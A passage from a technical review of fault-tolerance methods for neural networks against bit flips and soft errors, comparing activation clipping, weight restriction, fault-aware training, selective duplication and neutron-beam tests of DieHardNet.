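Suppose a fault replaces a correct activation *v* with a value far above the threshold *T*. Capping leaves an error of *T* − *v*, and zeroing leaves an error of *v*, so zeroing is more accurate when *v* is less than half of *T*. Most activations are small compared with their layer's maximum, which favours zeroing. But capping does much less harm when a correct activation exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 10 and a correct value of 12, capping changes the value by 2 and zeroing changes it by 12.

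Chen and colleagues decided against using zeroing in Ranger after zeroing spoiled the results for three of five inputs to VGG16, which is a very small sample. Geissler and colleagues made a far larger comparison, testing 500 sets of weight faults on 1,000 images each and 100,000 sets of faults in layer outputs on one image each. Their thresholds were the profiled maxima, which no activation exceeded in the fault-free test, so capping and zeroing had the same accuracy in normal operation.

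Zeroing clearly outperformed capping against weight faults, and it also did better against faults in layer outputs. For output faults, it reduced the SDC rate to less than 0.5%, at least 38 times lower than the unprotected rate.

Geissler and colleagues also tried three more elaborate repairs:

- Backflip infers from the size of a faulty value which bit probably flipped. A value above 2⁶⁴ × T must come from the top exponent bit, so the original was between 0 and 2, and Backflip substitutes 0. It replaces values between 2T and 2⁶⁴ × T with 2, and values between T and 2T with T.
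- FmapAvg replaces each out-of-range value with the average, at the same position, of the layer's undamaged feature maps.
- FmapRescale squeezes the out-of-range values back into the permitted range, which preserves their order.

Backflip did about as well as zeroing. FmapAvg matched them against weight faults but did worse when several faults hit layer outputs, and FmapRescale was less effective than zeroing in both cases. The extra computation therefore brought no clear benefit. Capping ran faster than zeroing in this experiment, but only because PyTorch has a built-in operation for capping, while zeroing took three operations.

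### From error rates to a safety case

Carmakers have to argue that a system is acceptably safe, and they set out the argument and its evidence in a document called a safety case. Geissler and colleagues built a prototype for range restriction. For each type of fault *i*, they define

P_loss(i) = P_failure(i) × [(1 − P_detection(i)) + (1 − P_mitigation(i))]

Risk = Σ P_loss(i) × Severity(i)

The bracket can be as large as 2, so P_loss is better read as a score than a probability. Range restriction does not affect how often faults occur, so the argument depends on detection, mitigation and severity.

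For detection, they treated any out-of-range activation as an alarm, and nearly every SDC raised one. Leaving aside runs that produced an infinity or a NaN, about 99% or more of the alarms from weight faults came with an SDC. The share fell to 82% for faults in VGG-16's layer outputs, because the network often classified the image correctly despite the large value. Such false alarms do little harm if the network zeroes the value and carries on, but they would matter more if each one made the car stop or run the calculation again.

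The evidence on mitigation came from comparing capping with zeroing. To assess severity, Geissler and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on traffic-camera images in 11 classes, which they grouped into vulnerable road users, other road users and background. They counted an error as critical if it moved an object into a less vulnerable group, such as mistaking a pedestrian for background. They did not count mistaking a car for a pedestrian as critical, since it would only make a vehicle more cautious.

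Weight faults mostly turned other objects into cars, and at most 41% of the resulting SDCs were critical. Faults in layer outputs most often turned objects into background, and up to 78% of those SDCs were critical. Range restriction reduced critical and non-critical errors in similar proportions. For example, zeroing and Backflip prevented over 99% of the weight-fault errors that turned a pedestrian into a car. This supports the claim that the remaining errors are no more dangerous on average than those removed, although the evidence comes from one network and a simple two-level severity scale.

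### A separate threshold for each neuron

In *FitAct*, Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues (2021) recorded the maximum output of every neuron in VGG16's second layer and found that the maxima varied widely. A layer-wide threshold has to be high enough for the neuron with the largest maximum, so it lets large errors through in neurons with small maxima. FitAct therefore gives every neuron its own threshold, λ.

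A large network has far too many neurons for a search by fault injection, so FitAct learns the thresholds by gradient descent, the method that normally trains a network's weights. Gradient descent needs to know how a small change in λ would change the output. The abrupt drop to zero in FT-ClipAct gives no usable answer, so FitAct replaces it with a smooth one:

f(x) = max(0, x / (1 + e^(k(x − λ))))

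The constant *k* is positive and controls how steep the drop is. The paper writes the exponent with the opposite sign, which gives the same function if *k* is negative. The exponential is close to zero when *x* is well below λ, so the output is almost exactly *x*, but it becomes very large once *x* is well above λ, which brings the output close to zero.

Training starts with each threshold λ set to its neuron's largest observed activation and keeps the network's weights fixed. It minimises the usual classification error plus a penalty proportional to the average of λ², so the thresholds shrink until shrinking them further would harm accuracy. For ResNet50, this took 21 minutes, compared with 340 minutes for ordinary training, and required no fault injection.

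In the paper's tests, FitAct preserved much more accuracy than FT-ClipAct. With faults in 3 × 10⁻⁶ of the stored bits, VGG16 kept an accuracy of 90.28% on CIFAR-10 with FitAct and 61.63% with FT-ClipAct, compared with 93.57% without faults. ResNet50 kept 84.81% with FitAct and 52.47% with FT-ClipAct. In VGG16, Ranger's protection broke down at fault rates above about 10⁻⁷ and FT-ClipAct's above about 10⁻⁶, while FitAct still gave acceptable accuracy at 10⁻⁵. FitAct increased running time by 5% to 11% and memory use by up to 5.4%.

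Ghavami and colleagues may have compared FitAct with a weakened version of FT-ClipAct. They describe FT-ClipAct as taking its threshold from the layer's maximum activation, which would leave out the search for a lower value. Ahmadilivani included the search and tested VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with the same 32-bit fixed-point format and fault rate. FT-ClipAct lost 3.19 percentage points of accuracy in that test, compared with 31.94 in the FitAct paper. The two VGG-16 networks were not identical, but FitAct lost about 3 points on both. Most of FitAct's apparent advantage on this network therefore probably came from lowering the thresholds, and much less from having one per neuron.

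### ProAct: fine thresholds only where they help

Storing a threshold for each neuron takes memory, and faults can corrupt the thresholds too. Ahmadilivani examined how errors spread through an AlexNet protected by FitAct and found that faults changed the activations only slightly in early layers but clearly in the last layers. ProAct, which Mousavi, Ahmadilivani and others introduced in 2024, therefore uses per-neuron thresholds only in the last layer before the output and a single threshold in each earlier layer.

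ProAct also trains the thresholds one layer at a time, from the last layer back to the first. FitAct adjusts them all at once, and Ahmadilivani showed on AlexNet that many of the resulting thresholds could go lower without any loss of fault-free accuracy. ProAct's training penalises wrong answers and large thresholds, and also any difference between the clipped network's output probabilities and those of the original, unclipped network, which acts as a teacher.

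The table gives Ahmadilivani's CIFAR-10 results as percentage points of accuracy lost relative to the original, fault-free network. The figure in brackets is the part of the loss that clipping causes even without faults.

| Network and bit error rate | FT-ClipAct | FitAct | ProAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 10⁻⁶ | 7.67 (0.90) | 4.34 (0.78) | 2.52 (0.29) |
| VGG-16, 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.19 (1.15) | 2.61 (1.14) | 1.88 (1.00) |
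| ResNet-50, 10⁻⁶ | 9.09 (4.69) | 1.53 (0.30) | 1.42 (0.22) |
| Extra memory | up to 0.0002% | 0.29% to 12.23% | 0.014% to 0.134% |

In ResNet-50, more than half of FT-ClipAct's accuracy loss is not caused by faults. ProAct is only slightly more accurate than FitAct on this network, but it needs about a ninetieth of the extra memory. ProAct's main advantage is therefore its lower memory use in ResNet-50 and its higher accuracy in AlexNet.

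Ranger gave the least protection in these tests. The thesis describes Ranger as setting out-of-range values to zero, whereas the original method caps them. If the code matches the description, the experiment compared two zeroing methods with different thresholds, and Ranger's poor result is further evidence that the profiled maximum is too high a threshold.

None of the methods kept accuracy high at the highest fault rates, up to 3 × 10⁻⁵. At these rates, faulty weights affect neurons throughout the network, and clipping zeroes so many activations that too little of the original signal remains. Better thresholds can raise the fault rate at which this happens but cannot prevent it, because zeroing a wrong value does not restore the right one.

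### Restricting the weights themselves

If the fault is in a stored weight, a designer can also restrict the weight's value before the network uses it. Unlike activations, weights do not change after training, so their largest and smallest values are known exactly, and a check against those limits never removes a correct weight.

Ahmadilivani applied such a check to three small LSTM networks that detected abnormal steps in patients' walking from sequences of measurements. The check sets any weight outside the range found after training to zero. The application required an accuracy above 80% and a minimum score for balancing missed cases and false alarms. Without protection, the networks failed to meet these requirements at bit error rates above 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. With the check, the smallest network met them at rates up to 10 times as high, and the other two at rates up to 20 times as high.

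*Enhancing Neural Network Robustness Against Fault Injection Through Non-linear Weight Transformations* (Fuengfusin and Tamukoh, 2024) passes each weight through a function that levels off, such as Tanh. The memory holds the original weight *w*, and the network computes with tanh(w), so a flip that turns *w* into 10³⁸ gives a weight of 1. If the memory held tanh(w) and the network used it directly, a flip could still make it enormous. The network trains with the function in place, so fault-free accuracy does not fall. After five rounds of extra training, ResNet18's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 69.76% to 70.33%.

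At a bit error rate of 10⁻⁵, the accuracy of the unprotected ResNet18 with 32-bit floating-point weights fell to 0.10%, the level of random guessing. With Tanh, accuracy averaged 67.26% over ten trials, so Tanh prevented about 96% of the loss. In an 8-bit fixed-point format that cannot represent values much beyond 4, the unprotected network lost only 18.83 percentage points. Tanh reduced this to 4.47 points, preventing about 76% of the loss. The narrow format already ruled out extreme weights, so the two protections partly overlap. At 10⁻⁴, even the networks with Tanh lost more than half their accuracy on ImageNet.

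### Bounded activations in compressed networks

Engineers often compress networks for cars and satellites by pruning, which removes less important parts, and quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits. Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2025), in *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection*, tested whether limiting activations still helps such networks. They trained versions of a network that labels each pixel of a road scene, using ReLU, Sigmoid (a smooth function with outputs between 0 and 1) or Hard Sigmoid (which approximates Sigmoid with straight lines). They then flipped single bits in the parameters and measured the share of pixels whose label changed.

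| Version | ReLU | Sigmoid | Hard Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 32-bit floating point | 4.21% | 2.55% | 2.30% |
| Pruned | 6.16% | 2.87% | 3.36% |
| Pruned and quantised | 0.76% | 0.14% | 0.24% |

The bounded functions left 55% to 61% of the errors in the original network, a weak result compared with those for clipping. One reason is that a flip in the top exponent bit turns any parameter between 1 and 2 into infinity or NaN, and limits on activations cannot repair a NaN. In the Sigmoid network, 14.48% of parameters were in that range, and flips in the top exponent bit changed 17.85% of pixels on average. So most of the remaining damage from that bit seems to come from values that clipping cannot handle.

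After pruning and quantisation, the bounded functions left only 18% to 32% of the errors. Number formats explain much of the apparent contradiction with the overlap that Fuengfusin and Tamukoh found. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues stored weights as 8-bit integers but kept biases, the constants that each layer adds to its sums, as 32-bit integers. Only the biases remained sensitive, and a flip in one can still produce a huge number. The comparison is also uneven because pruning removed more from the ReLU network than from the Sigmoid one.

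Protecting the network with Sigmoid made it less accurate and much slower. A class-weighted score for how well the predicted regions matched the true ones fell from 88.54 with ReLU to 84.75 with Sigmoid and 82.69 with Hard Sigmoid. The processor could not compute Sigmoid directly, so that version ran at 0.59 frames per second, compared with 22.68 for ReLU and 19.83 for Hard Sigmoid. A clipped ReLU avoids most of this loss because it leaves normal activations unchanged.

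Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, argue that 8-bit quantisation already removes most catastrophic bit flips, and that clipping mainly suits classifiers. A network that outputs a number depends on the exact size of its internal values, so clipping may damage it or have no effect. The Ranger results only partly support this, because Ranger protected the Dave steering model poorly but worked very well on the Comma.ai model, which also outputs a number.

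### Adding selective duplication

Zeroing discards information that a second copy could restore. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues suggest combining bounded activations with redundancy for the most critical parameters, but do not test this. Ahmadilivani and colleagues test such a combination. They estimate how strongly each channel's weights influence the network's scores, duplicate the most influential channels, and add a correction layer that uses each channel's normal range.

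If only one copy of a value is out of range, the correction layer uses the other. If both are in range but differ, it uses the smaller, because networks tolerate errors that make values smaller better than errors that make them larger. It outputs zero if both copies are out of range, or if an out-of-range value is in a channel with no copy. It also replaces every NaN with zero, whereas ordinary clipping leaves NaNs in place.

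The experiments nearly separate the effects of the two defences. When some channels were duplicated and the rest had no range checks, AlexNet still lost a great deal of accuracy at a bit error rate of 10⁻⁴, even with 90% of channels duplicated. It was reliable only when every channel was duplicated, which doubled memory and computation. With range checks and no selective duplication, AlexNet and two VGG networks lost less than 4 points of accuracy at error rates between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, and ran at most 11.4% slower than without protection.

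Duplicating 15% of the channels on top of the range checks cut the remaining loss by 17% in AlexNet, 38% in VGG-11 and 24% in VGG-16. In AlexNet, that reduction was less than 0.7 percentage points. The duplication increased running time by a further 6.7–12%.

By the definitions used earlier, the two defences look complementary. Ahmadilivani and colleagues do not report results for 15% duplication alone, but it can hardly have helped at these error rates if 90% was not enough. Its residual fraction would then be close to 1, so if the defences were independent, the pair would leave about as much as range checks alone. In fact it left 17% to 38% less. Damage in unprotected channels probably outweighs any benefit from duplication until range checks limit that damage. However, the design always duplicates the network's last layer, so the version with only range checks apparently had some duplication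 too.

To offset the added computation, Ahmadilivani and colleagues first pruned the least influential channels. This removed 84% of AlexNet's parameters, and the pruned and protected network ran 6% faster than the unprotected original. It also withstood faults better than the unpruned version. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues found that pruning made networks more fragile, but they measured the damage per flip, and at a fixed bit error rate fewer flips occur in a smaller network.

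SentinelNN, an open-source tool presented in Ahmadilivani's thesis, implements this approach. It prunes a network, duplicates the most vulnerable of the remaining channels and applies a Ranger limit to each layer instead of a separate range to each channel. Without protection, the image classifier VGG-19 lost 70 points of accuracy at a bit error rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. With SentinelNN, it lost less than about 5 points at ten times that rate. Duplicating 20% of channels worked better than duplicating 10%, but Ahmadilivani did not test the tool without duplication or without Ranger, so the contribution of each is unknown. Pruning also lowered fault-free accuracy by 3.9 to 5.3 points in the two networks tested, which is about the same as the loss from faults with the protection in place.

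## FAT and later work: training networks with injected faults

Fault-aware training prepares a network to work with wrong values, since clipping cannot restore the correct ones. *FAT* (Zahid, Gambardella and colleagues, 2020) applied this training to networks that run on FPGAs, chips whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. Most of these networks use one or two bits per weight and one to four per activation so that they fit on small FPGAs.

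### How FAT injects faults

Zahid and colleagues insert an injection layer after the network's activation functions or pooling steps. For each activation α, the layer draws a random number *r* between 0 and 1 and compares it with the injection probability *p*:

α̂ = a random permitted value if r < p, and α̂ = α otherwise

The permitted values are those the number format can hold. One-bit activations can only be −1 or 1, so with *p* = 5% the layer sets about 2.5% of them to −1 and 2.5% to 1. The following layers use the corrupted values to compute the network's answer.

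The training program then works backwards from the loss *L*, the measure of error that training minimises. It calculates a gradient for each activation, which shows how much the loss would change if that activation changed slightly. Where the injection layer has replaced an activation, the original value had no effect on the answer, so FAT sets its gradient to zero:

∂L/∂α = 0 if r < p, and ∂L/∂α = ∂L/∂α̂ otherwise

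This stops training from adjusting earlier weights based on a value that the network never used. Later layers still receive gradients, so they learn to reach the right answer from the remaining activations. The finished network does not need the injection layer.

The fault pattern depends on the chip. In Zahid and colleagues' main design, each processing element computes one or more whole channels of a layer's output, so a faulty element can corrupt an entire channel. To imitate this, the injection layer draws one random number per channel and applies it to every position in that channel. A fault in the link between two layers instead corrupts the same pixel in every channel, because the link carries one pixel at a time. For that pattern, the injection layer draws one number per pixel and applies it across all channels.

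Injecting faults too often harms the network. With *p* = 5% in every layer at once, the one-bit network's fault-free accuracy fell from 84.57% to 82.57%. Injecting into only one layer per epoch (a pass through the training data) raised it to 85.07%, and Zahid and colleagues used this version for most of their experiments. They got the best results with *p* between 1% and 10%.

### What carries over to soft errors

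FAT injects stuck-at faults, in which a permanent defect holds a value constant. A soft error can act like a stuck-at fault on an FPGA, whose circuits are defined by a configuration memory. If a particle flips a bit in the configuration memory, the circuit stays wrong until the system rewrites that memory.

The persistence of the faults does not limit the result much, because the network classifies each image separately. If it tolerates a stuck channel on every image, it should also tolerate the same corruption on a single image. The shape and size of the error matter more. A flip in an arithmetic unit often corrupts just one value, which is much milder than losing a channel. But a fault in a one-bit network can only turn −1 into 1 or the reverse, while a flip in a BF16 number can produce 10³⁸. FAT therefore shows that a network can learn to work without a channel, but not that it can learn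 to tolerate enormous values, which are the errors that clipping handles best.

### Accuracy with and without a stuck channel

Zahid and colleagues tested each network by forcing one channel at a time to each permitted value and recording the lowest accuracy that resulted. The table compares ordinary training with FAT, using *p* = 5% for CIFAR-10 and 2.5% for ImageNet.

| Network | Ordinary, no fault | Ordinary, worst channel | FAT, no fault | FAT, worst channel |
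|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1-bit weights, 1-bit activations | 84.57% | 50.83% | 85.07% | 81.26% |
| CIFAR-10, 1-bit weights, 2-bit activations | 87.46% | 64.41% | 88.31% | 84.78% |
| CIFAR-10, 1-bit weights, 4-bit activations | 89.13% | 80.69% | 89.74% | 88.45% |
| CIFAR-10, 2-bit weights, 2-bit activations | 88.25% | 67.98% | 88.96% | 86.07% |
| ImageNet | 54.16% | 22.80% | 54.19% | 49.92% |

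FAT reduced the worst-case accuracy loss to between 11% and 15% of the loss without it, with each loss measured from that network's own fault-free accuracy. It also raised fault-free accuracy slightly in every row. Zahid and colleagues explain that injected faults make a network less likely to fit its training data too closely, much as dropout does by setting random activations to zero during training.

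Dropout2D, a variant of dropout that zeroes whole channels, protected against stuck channels about as well as FAT did. Its worst-case accuracy was higher than FAT's in four of the five networks compared, even though its training never included a channel stuck at a non-zero value. It did less well than FAT when the test corrupted one pixel in every channel. In that test, the network with one-bit weights and two-bit activations had a worst-case accuracy of 64.93% with ordinary training, 82.48% with Dropout2D and 86.55% with FAT trained on that pattern. The shape of the injected fault seems to matter more than its values.

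### Adding partial triplication

Zahid and colleagues combined FAT with a partial form of triple modular redundancy. They ranked a network's channels by how much accuracy fell when each one was stuck, then triplicated only the most critical. To achieve a worst-case error of 13.84% in the network with two-bit weights and activations, they had to triplicate 278 of about 1,900 channels after ordinary training, but only two after FAT.

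This experiment covers all four cases: neither defence, training alone, triplication alone and both. Without triplication, the worst-case error is 32.02% after ordinary training and 13.93% after FAT. Triplicating two channels therefore seems to have reduced the FAT network's worst-case error by less than 0.1 percentage points, with almost all of the improvement coming from training.

The earlier test for independence does not suit these figures, because a worst case depends on the most vulnerable unprotected channel, not on the total number of errors. Once the designer has triplicated every channel, a single stuck channel does no harm, whether or not the network was trained with FAT. For anything less than this full protection, FAT reduces the amount of hardware needed to reach a given level.

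### Several random flips in 8-bit networks

Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training*, used faults much closer to soft errors. They flipped a chosen number of random bits each time a network ran. They used two networks, a small one for recognising handwritten digits and a MobileNetV2 trained on CIFAR-10. Both stored weights and activations as 8-bit integers, but used 32-bit integers for biases and accumulators, which hold the running sums of products.

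If a 1% loss of accuracy is acceptable, fault-aware training lets the digit-recognition network withstand over 50% more bit flips than ordinary training does, and lets MobileNetV2 withstand three times as many. These gains are based on the assumption that separate hardware protects all the 32-bit values.

A bit flip can push those values far outside their normal range. The product of two 8-bit integers is at most 16,384 in magnitude, so even a sum of 1,000 products stays below 2²⁴. The highest bits of the accumulator are normally unused, and flipping the one worth 2³⁰ changes the sum by more than a billion. During inference, the conversion back to 8 bits caps the result at the largest value the format allows, much as Ranger would. The error can still be large, and when Vinck and colleagues corrupted one type of value at a time, the network was most sensitive to errors in the 32-bit values.

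Training has a further problem, because the conversion depends on a scale factor *s*:

stored integer = round(x / s), limited to between −128 and 127

Training keeps adjusting *s* to fit the range of values in the network, and Vinck and colleagues found that large faults made *s* unstable. As a hypothetical example, suppose *s* is 0.05, so an activation of 1 becomes the integer 20. If a flip makes the range look a million times wider, *s* could grow to 50,000, and every ordinary activation would round to zero. To avoid this instability, Vinck and colleagues injected no faults into biases or accumulators during fault-aware training. They also assumed that hardware protects the control logic, and they left out particle strikes that flip several bits at once.

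The ordinary networks apparently had the same protection in this comparison. If so, the experiment measures what training adds to partly protected hardware, not what training achieves alone. Range checks on the accumulators might remove the most harmful faults with less hardware than full redundancy, but Vinck and colleagues did not try this.

Their training also used the same number of flips as each test, so the results at different fault counts come from different networks. An engineer has to choose one network before knowing how many faults will occur. The paper reports identical fault-free accuracy for both kinds of training. But if the zero-fault test followed the same rule, its "fault-aware" network was trained without any faults, and the match doesn't show whether training with faults lowers fault-free accuracy.

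### Weight clipping and training, separately and together

*Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2020) shows more clearly how training combines with another software defence. The goal was to save energy by running memory at a voltage so low that some cells fail. These errors are not soft errors, because a weak cell usually keeps failing at the same voltage, and they are far more frequent. At a bit error rate of 1%, about 440,000 bits are wrong in a network of 5.5 million weights, and 13.5% of 64-bit words contain two or more errors, which SEC-DED cannot correct. Stutz and colleagues therefore offer their method as an alternative to ECC and do not test the two together.

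Changing only how the network rounds and encodes its 8-bit weights lowered the classification error on CIFAR-10 from 72.65% to 32.05% at a 1% bit error rate, with almost no effect when there were no faults. All the comparisons below use the improved rounding and encoding.

Stutz and colleagues clip weights rather than activations. They hold every weight between −w_max and w_max during training, and nothing checks the values when the finished network runs. Their explanation for why this helps is that training rewards confident answers, and a network with small weights can only be confident if many weights contribute, so each flip matters less. Making errors smaller is not enough alone, because the correct weights shrink too. When they scaled down an ordinary network's weights to the same range, its error stayed at about 35%, while training with the limit lowered it to 16%. Consistent with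 their explanation, rewarding less confident answers raised the error of one clipped network from 13.08% to 29.40%.

Random bit error training (RandBET) runs each batch of images through the network twice, once with correct weights and once with new random bit flips in the stored weights. It combines the two gradients to update the correct weights. RandBET uses the gradient at a corrupted weight to update that weight's correct value, whereas FAT sets the gradient at a corrupted activation to zero. Injection begins only after the loss has fallen to a set level, because faults at the start of training can prevent the network from learning.

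The table gives the classification error on CIFAR-10. The residual fraction is measured against the 4.32% error of the undefended network without faults.

| Defence | Error without faults | Error at 1% bit error rate | Residual fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.32% | 32.05% | 100% |
| RandBET, with a very loose weight limit of 1 | 7.38% | 14.90% | 38% |
| Weight clipping at 0.1 | 4.82% | 8.93% | 17% |
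| Both, with a weight limit of 0.1 | 4.90% | 7.41% | 11% |

If the two defences were independent, together they would leave about 6%, and if they were redundant, 17%. They left 11%, so they partly overlap. This gives only partial support to Stutz and colleagues, who describe the two effects as "somewhat orthogonal" because clipping makes the network rely on more weights, while RandBET on its own produces more extreme weights.

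Weight clipping accounts for most of the improvement at this bit error rate. Tightening the limit to 0.05 lowered the error to 7.18% without any injected faults, which is better than combining both defences at a limit of 0.1. Adding RandBET at 0.05 lowered it only to 6.73%. Milazzo, Fosson and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Pretraining and Quantization for Fault Tolerant Neural Networks*, likewise cite earlier findings that fault-aware training helps less than changes to a network's architecture. Training with injected faults matters more when bit errors are very frequent. On handwritten digits with 2-bit weights and a bit error rate of 12.5%, RandBET kept the error at 0.9%, while weight clipping alone gave 90%, the level of random guessing.

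### Training a network to suit its other defence

Zahid and colleagues trained their network and then chose which channels to triplicate. Two methods from 2026 use training to make a particular second defence more effective.

Ma and Bloom train small 8-bit networks so that each layer's values closely follow a limited set of smooth, wave-like patterns. During training, they also set blocks of inputs and weights to zero or reverse their signs. When the network runs, a program looks for values that break these patterns and rebuilds them from the others. For the same trained network, turning on this repair reduced the extra error from faults by about 23% on average.

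That figure overstates the repair's benefit to a designer. Compared with a network that had fault-aware training but neither the patterns nor the repair, the full method reduced the added error by only 13.7%. The two figures differ because making the values follow a pattern leaves the network more vulnerable when the repair is off. The repair also roughly doubles the number of multiplications, and increases it further for small batches.

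Ma and Bloom compared their method with SEC-DED but did not combine the two. SEC-DED gave better protection at low fault rates, where it can correct most errors, and their method did better when bursts of several flips were common. They assumed that a third of particle strikes flip more than one bit. When they lowered that share to a tenth, SEC-DED withstood more damage before the network's error rose by 5%.

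Rahaman and Bhunia (2026), in *LEAN*, do combine training with an error-correcting code, although they do not inject faults. They estimate the damage from a flip as

damage = |∂L/∂w| × Δ

where Δ is the change in the weight *w* when its sign bit flips. Ten extra epochs of training reduce both factors, mainly for the most sensitive weights. A code then protects the top four bits of the most sensitive 1%.

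In their tests, an attacker repeatedly flipped the most damaging bit it could find. An ordinary ResNet-18 with this code fell to random guessing on CIFAR-10 by 300 flips. With the extra training, the network with the same code kept 94% accuracy after 300 flips in all three training runs, and after 500 in two of them. Rahaman and Bhunia counted every flip in a protected bit as corrected instead of simulating the code. Soft errors strike at random and mostly hit weights that matter little, so the benefit against them is probably smaller.

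### Objections to fault-aware training

Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026), in *ESupNNet*, object that training a large network with faults uses a lot of energy. The evidence is mixed. RandBET's second pass doubles the computation, and training time roughly tripled in practice because the code that injected the faults was slow. FAT needed no extra epochs. Rahaman and Bhunia's ten epochs took about 1.5 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning (further training of an existing network). The extra energy is used only during training, whereas redundant hardware uses power on every run, so the objection matters most for networks that run rarely or need retraining for each new fault scenario. It is also more serious for language models, whose training is expensive even without faults.

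Cano-Páez and colleagues also warn that the training can reduce accuracy when there are no faults. FAT raised fault-free accuracy at moderate injection rates, but at *p* = 15% the one-bit network scored 84.25%, below the 84.57% it reached with ordinary training. In Ma and Bloom's six networks, the fault-free error rose by a median of 0.3%, but by 11.8% in a network that predicts when boiling in a reactor becomes dangerous. Part of that increase may come from their pattern constraint, not from the injected faults.

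As with Ranger's tighter caps, even a small loss of accuracy can outweigh the benefit when faults are rare. At a bit error rate of 10⁻⁴, Stutz and colleagues' undefended network had an error of 4.60%, compared with 5.05% for the network with both defences at a weight limit of 0.1. The defended network became more accurate only at a bit error rate between 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. Ma and Bloom put the upset rate in low Earth orbit at about one per million bits per day, so stored weights would take about 100 days to reach a bit error rate of 10⁻⁴ if nothing refreshed them. In an airliner, 10,000 hours of flight would produce a bit error rate of only 4 × 10⁻⁷. A floating-point network would break even at a much lower bit error rate, because a single flip can do far more harm.

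A network may also learn to tolerate only the faults used in training. Stutz and colleagues showed this by training a network on one fixed set of bit errors affecting 2.5% of the bits. Its error was 7.87% with that set, but 14.14% with only some of those bit errors. A version with weight clipping had an error of 7.41% with the fixed set and 61.59% with random bit errors at the same rate.

Drawing new bit flips at every step largely solved this problem. RandBET networks had errors of 9.00% and 9.37% with faults measured on two chips, at bit error rates of about 1.1% and 2.75%, even though the faults on one chip clustered in columns. The bit error rate used in training still mattered. With a weight limit of 0.1, a network trained at 1% had an error of 27.21% when tested at 2.5%, no better than weight clipping alone. Training at 2% lowered this to 10.91%.

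Training faults do not always have to match real ones closely. When Ma and Bloom replaced their zeroed and sign-reversed blocks with the exact bit flips used in testing, the result differed by only 3.3%, which could be chance. However, both versions corrupted stored weights and included the runtime repair. Training against a different kind of disturbance can even be harmful. *Mind the Scaling Factors* reports that networks trained to resist deliberately altered input images were more vulnerable to hardware errors than ordinary ones, and links this to the scale factors that convert their values to integers. To match real faults more closely, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues train on error patterns derived from radiation experiments.

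The hardest objection to answer is that fault-aware training changes the weights, so a carmaker that had already trained and validated a network would have to repeat the safety tests. Rahaman and Bhunia's fine-tuning shortens the training but not the validation. Any retraining also requires suitable data, which a company that bought the network may not have. Milazzo and colleagues point out that activation clipping can be added after training.

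Cano-Páez and colleagues propose leaving the original network unchanged and adding a small second network that checks its class scores. A picture of a 5 usually also produces fairly high scores for 3, 8 and 9, so an unusual combination of scores can reveal a fault. The second network detected single errors in the stored parameters with over 90% accuracy. It does not correct them, and rerunning the image would give the same wrong answer until the system reloaded the damaged weights.

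## DieHardNet: clipping and fault-aware training under a neutron beam, with and without ECC

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues tested DieHardNet, an image classifier that combines clipped activations with fault-aware training, on GPUs in a beam of neutrons, which cause many of the soft errors at ground level. They tested one of the GPUs with ECC both enabled and disabled. The earlier experiments in this report mostly used simulated faults, and none compared the same network with and without real ECC.

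A neutron can strike any circuit on the chip, including schedulers and control logic that fault-injection software cannot reach. But a beam test shows only the final output, not where the neutron hit, and it produces few critical errors. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues therefore also used two kinds of simulation.

### What one neutron does to a layer's output

GPUs compute most neural network layers as matrix multiplications. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, by several of the same researchers, exposed two NVIDIA GPUs to neutrons while they multiplied large matrices. The errors fell into four patterns: one wrong element, several wrong elements in one row or column, a rectangular block, or wrong elements scattered at random. In most cases, a single neutron corrupted more than one element.

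Block errors arise because a GPU cuts the matrices into tiles that fit in a core's cache and assigns many threads to each tile. If a fault sends a thread to the wrong core, or stops threads from synchronising, it can corrupt the whole tile. A flipped bit in a register or cache usually corrupts only one element or one line. ECC corrects those flips, so switching it on leaves fewer errors, but block errors make up a larger share of them.

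The share of SDCs that are critical also rises when ECC is on. It rose from 8% to 61% in YOLOv1, an object detector, and from 5% to 25% in Faster R-CNN, another detector. The paper concludes that ECC mostly removes errors that the networks would have tolerated anyway.

The effect of ECC on the absolute number of critical errors is less clear. The paper reports that the total SDC rate with ECC was 21% "less" for YOLOv1 and 13.6% less for Faster R-CNN. Taken literally, this would mean ECC multiplied critical errors by six in YOLOv1 and by four in Faster R-CNN. If the rates instead fell *to* 21% and 13.6% of their original level, critical errors rose by about 60% in YOLOv1 and fell by about a third in Faster R-CNN. The second reading seems more likely, since ECC cuts errors in plain matrix multiplication about tenfold.

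Simple fault injection does not reproduce these patterns. When the researchers flipped one bit in an instruction's output, only one matrix element was wrong. When they put random values in all 32 threads of a warp (the group of threads that a GPU runs together), at least 95% of the errors were blocks if the GPU's special matrix circuits were not in use. On YOLOv3, a mix of fault types gave about the same share of critical errors as the beam. Single flips understated that share by a factor of 3.5 with 16-bit numbers and 8.7 with 32-bit numbers.

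Zeros did much less harm than random values. With 16-bit numbers, setting a whole warp's outputs to zero changed the network's output half as often as the full mix of faults did. With 32-bit numbers, it did so less than a sixth as often. The many zeros that Tung and colleagues found are therefore less worrying for classifiers. Clipping cannot catch them, but a network can often do without the missing values.

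### Four changes to an ordinary classifier

DieHardNet starts from ResNet44, a 44-layer residual network. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has photographs of the same size in 100 classes.

DieHardNet first replaces ReLU with ReLU6, which caps activations at 6. It uses ReLU6 from the start of training, so the weights adapt to the cap. Hong and colleagues lost a great deal of accuracy when they added ReLU6 to an AlexNet that was already trained. DieHardNet also doesn't need to profile activations, as Ranger does, or search for a threshold.

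The second change moves the cap. In most image classifiers, each convolution feeds a batch normalisation step, which feeds the activation function. Batch normalisation puts the values in each channel on a common scale:

BatchNorm(x) = γ · (x − mean) / √(variance + ε) + β

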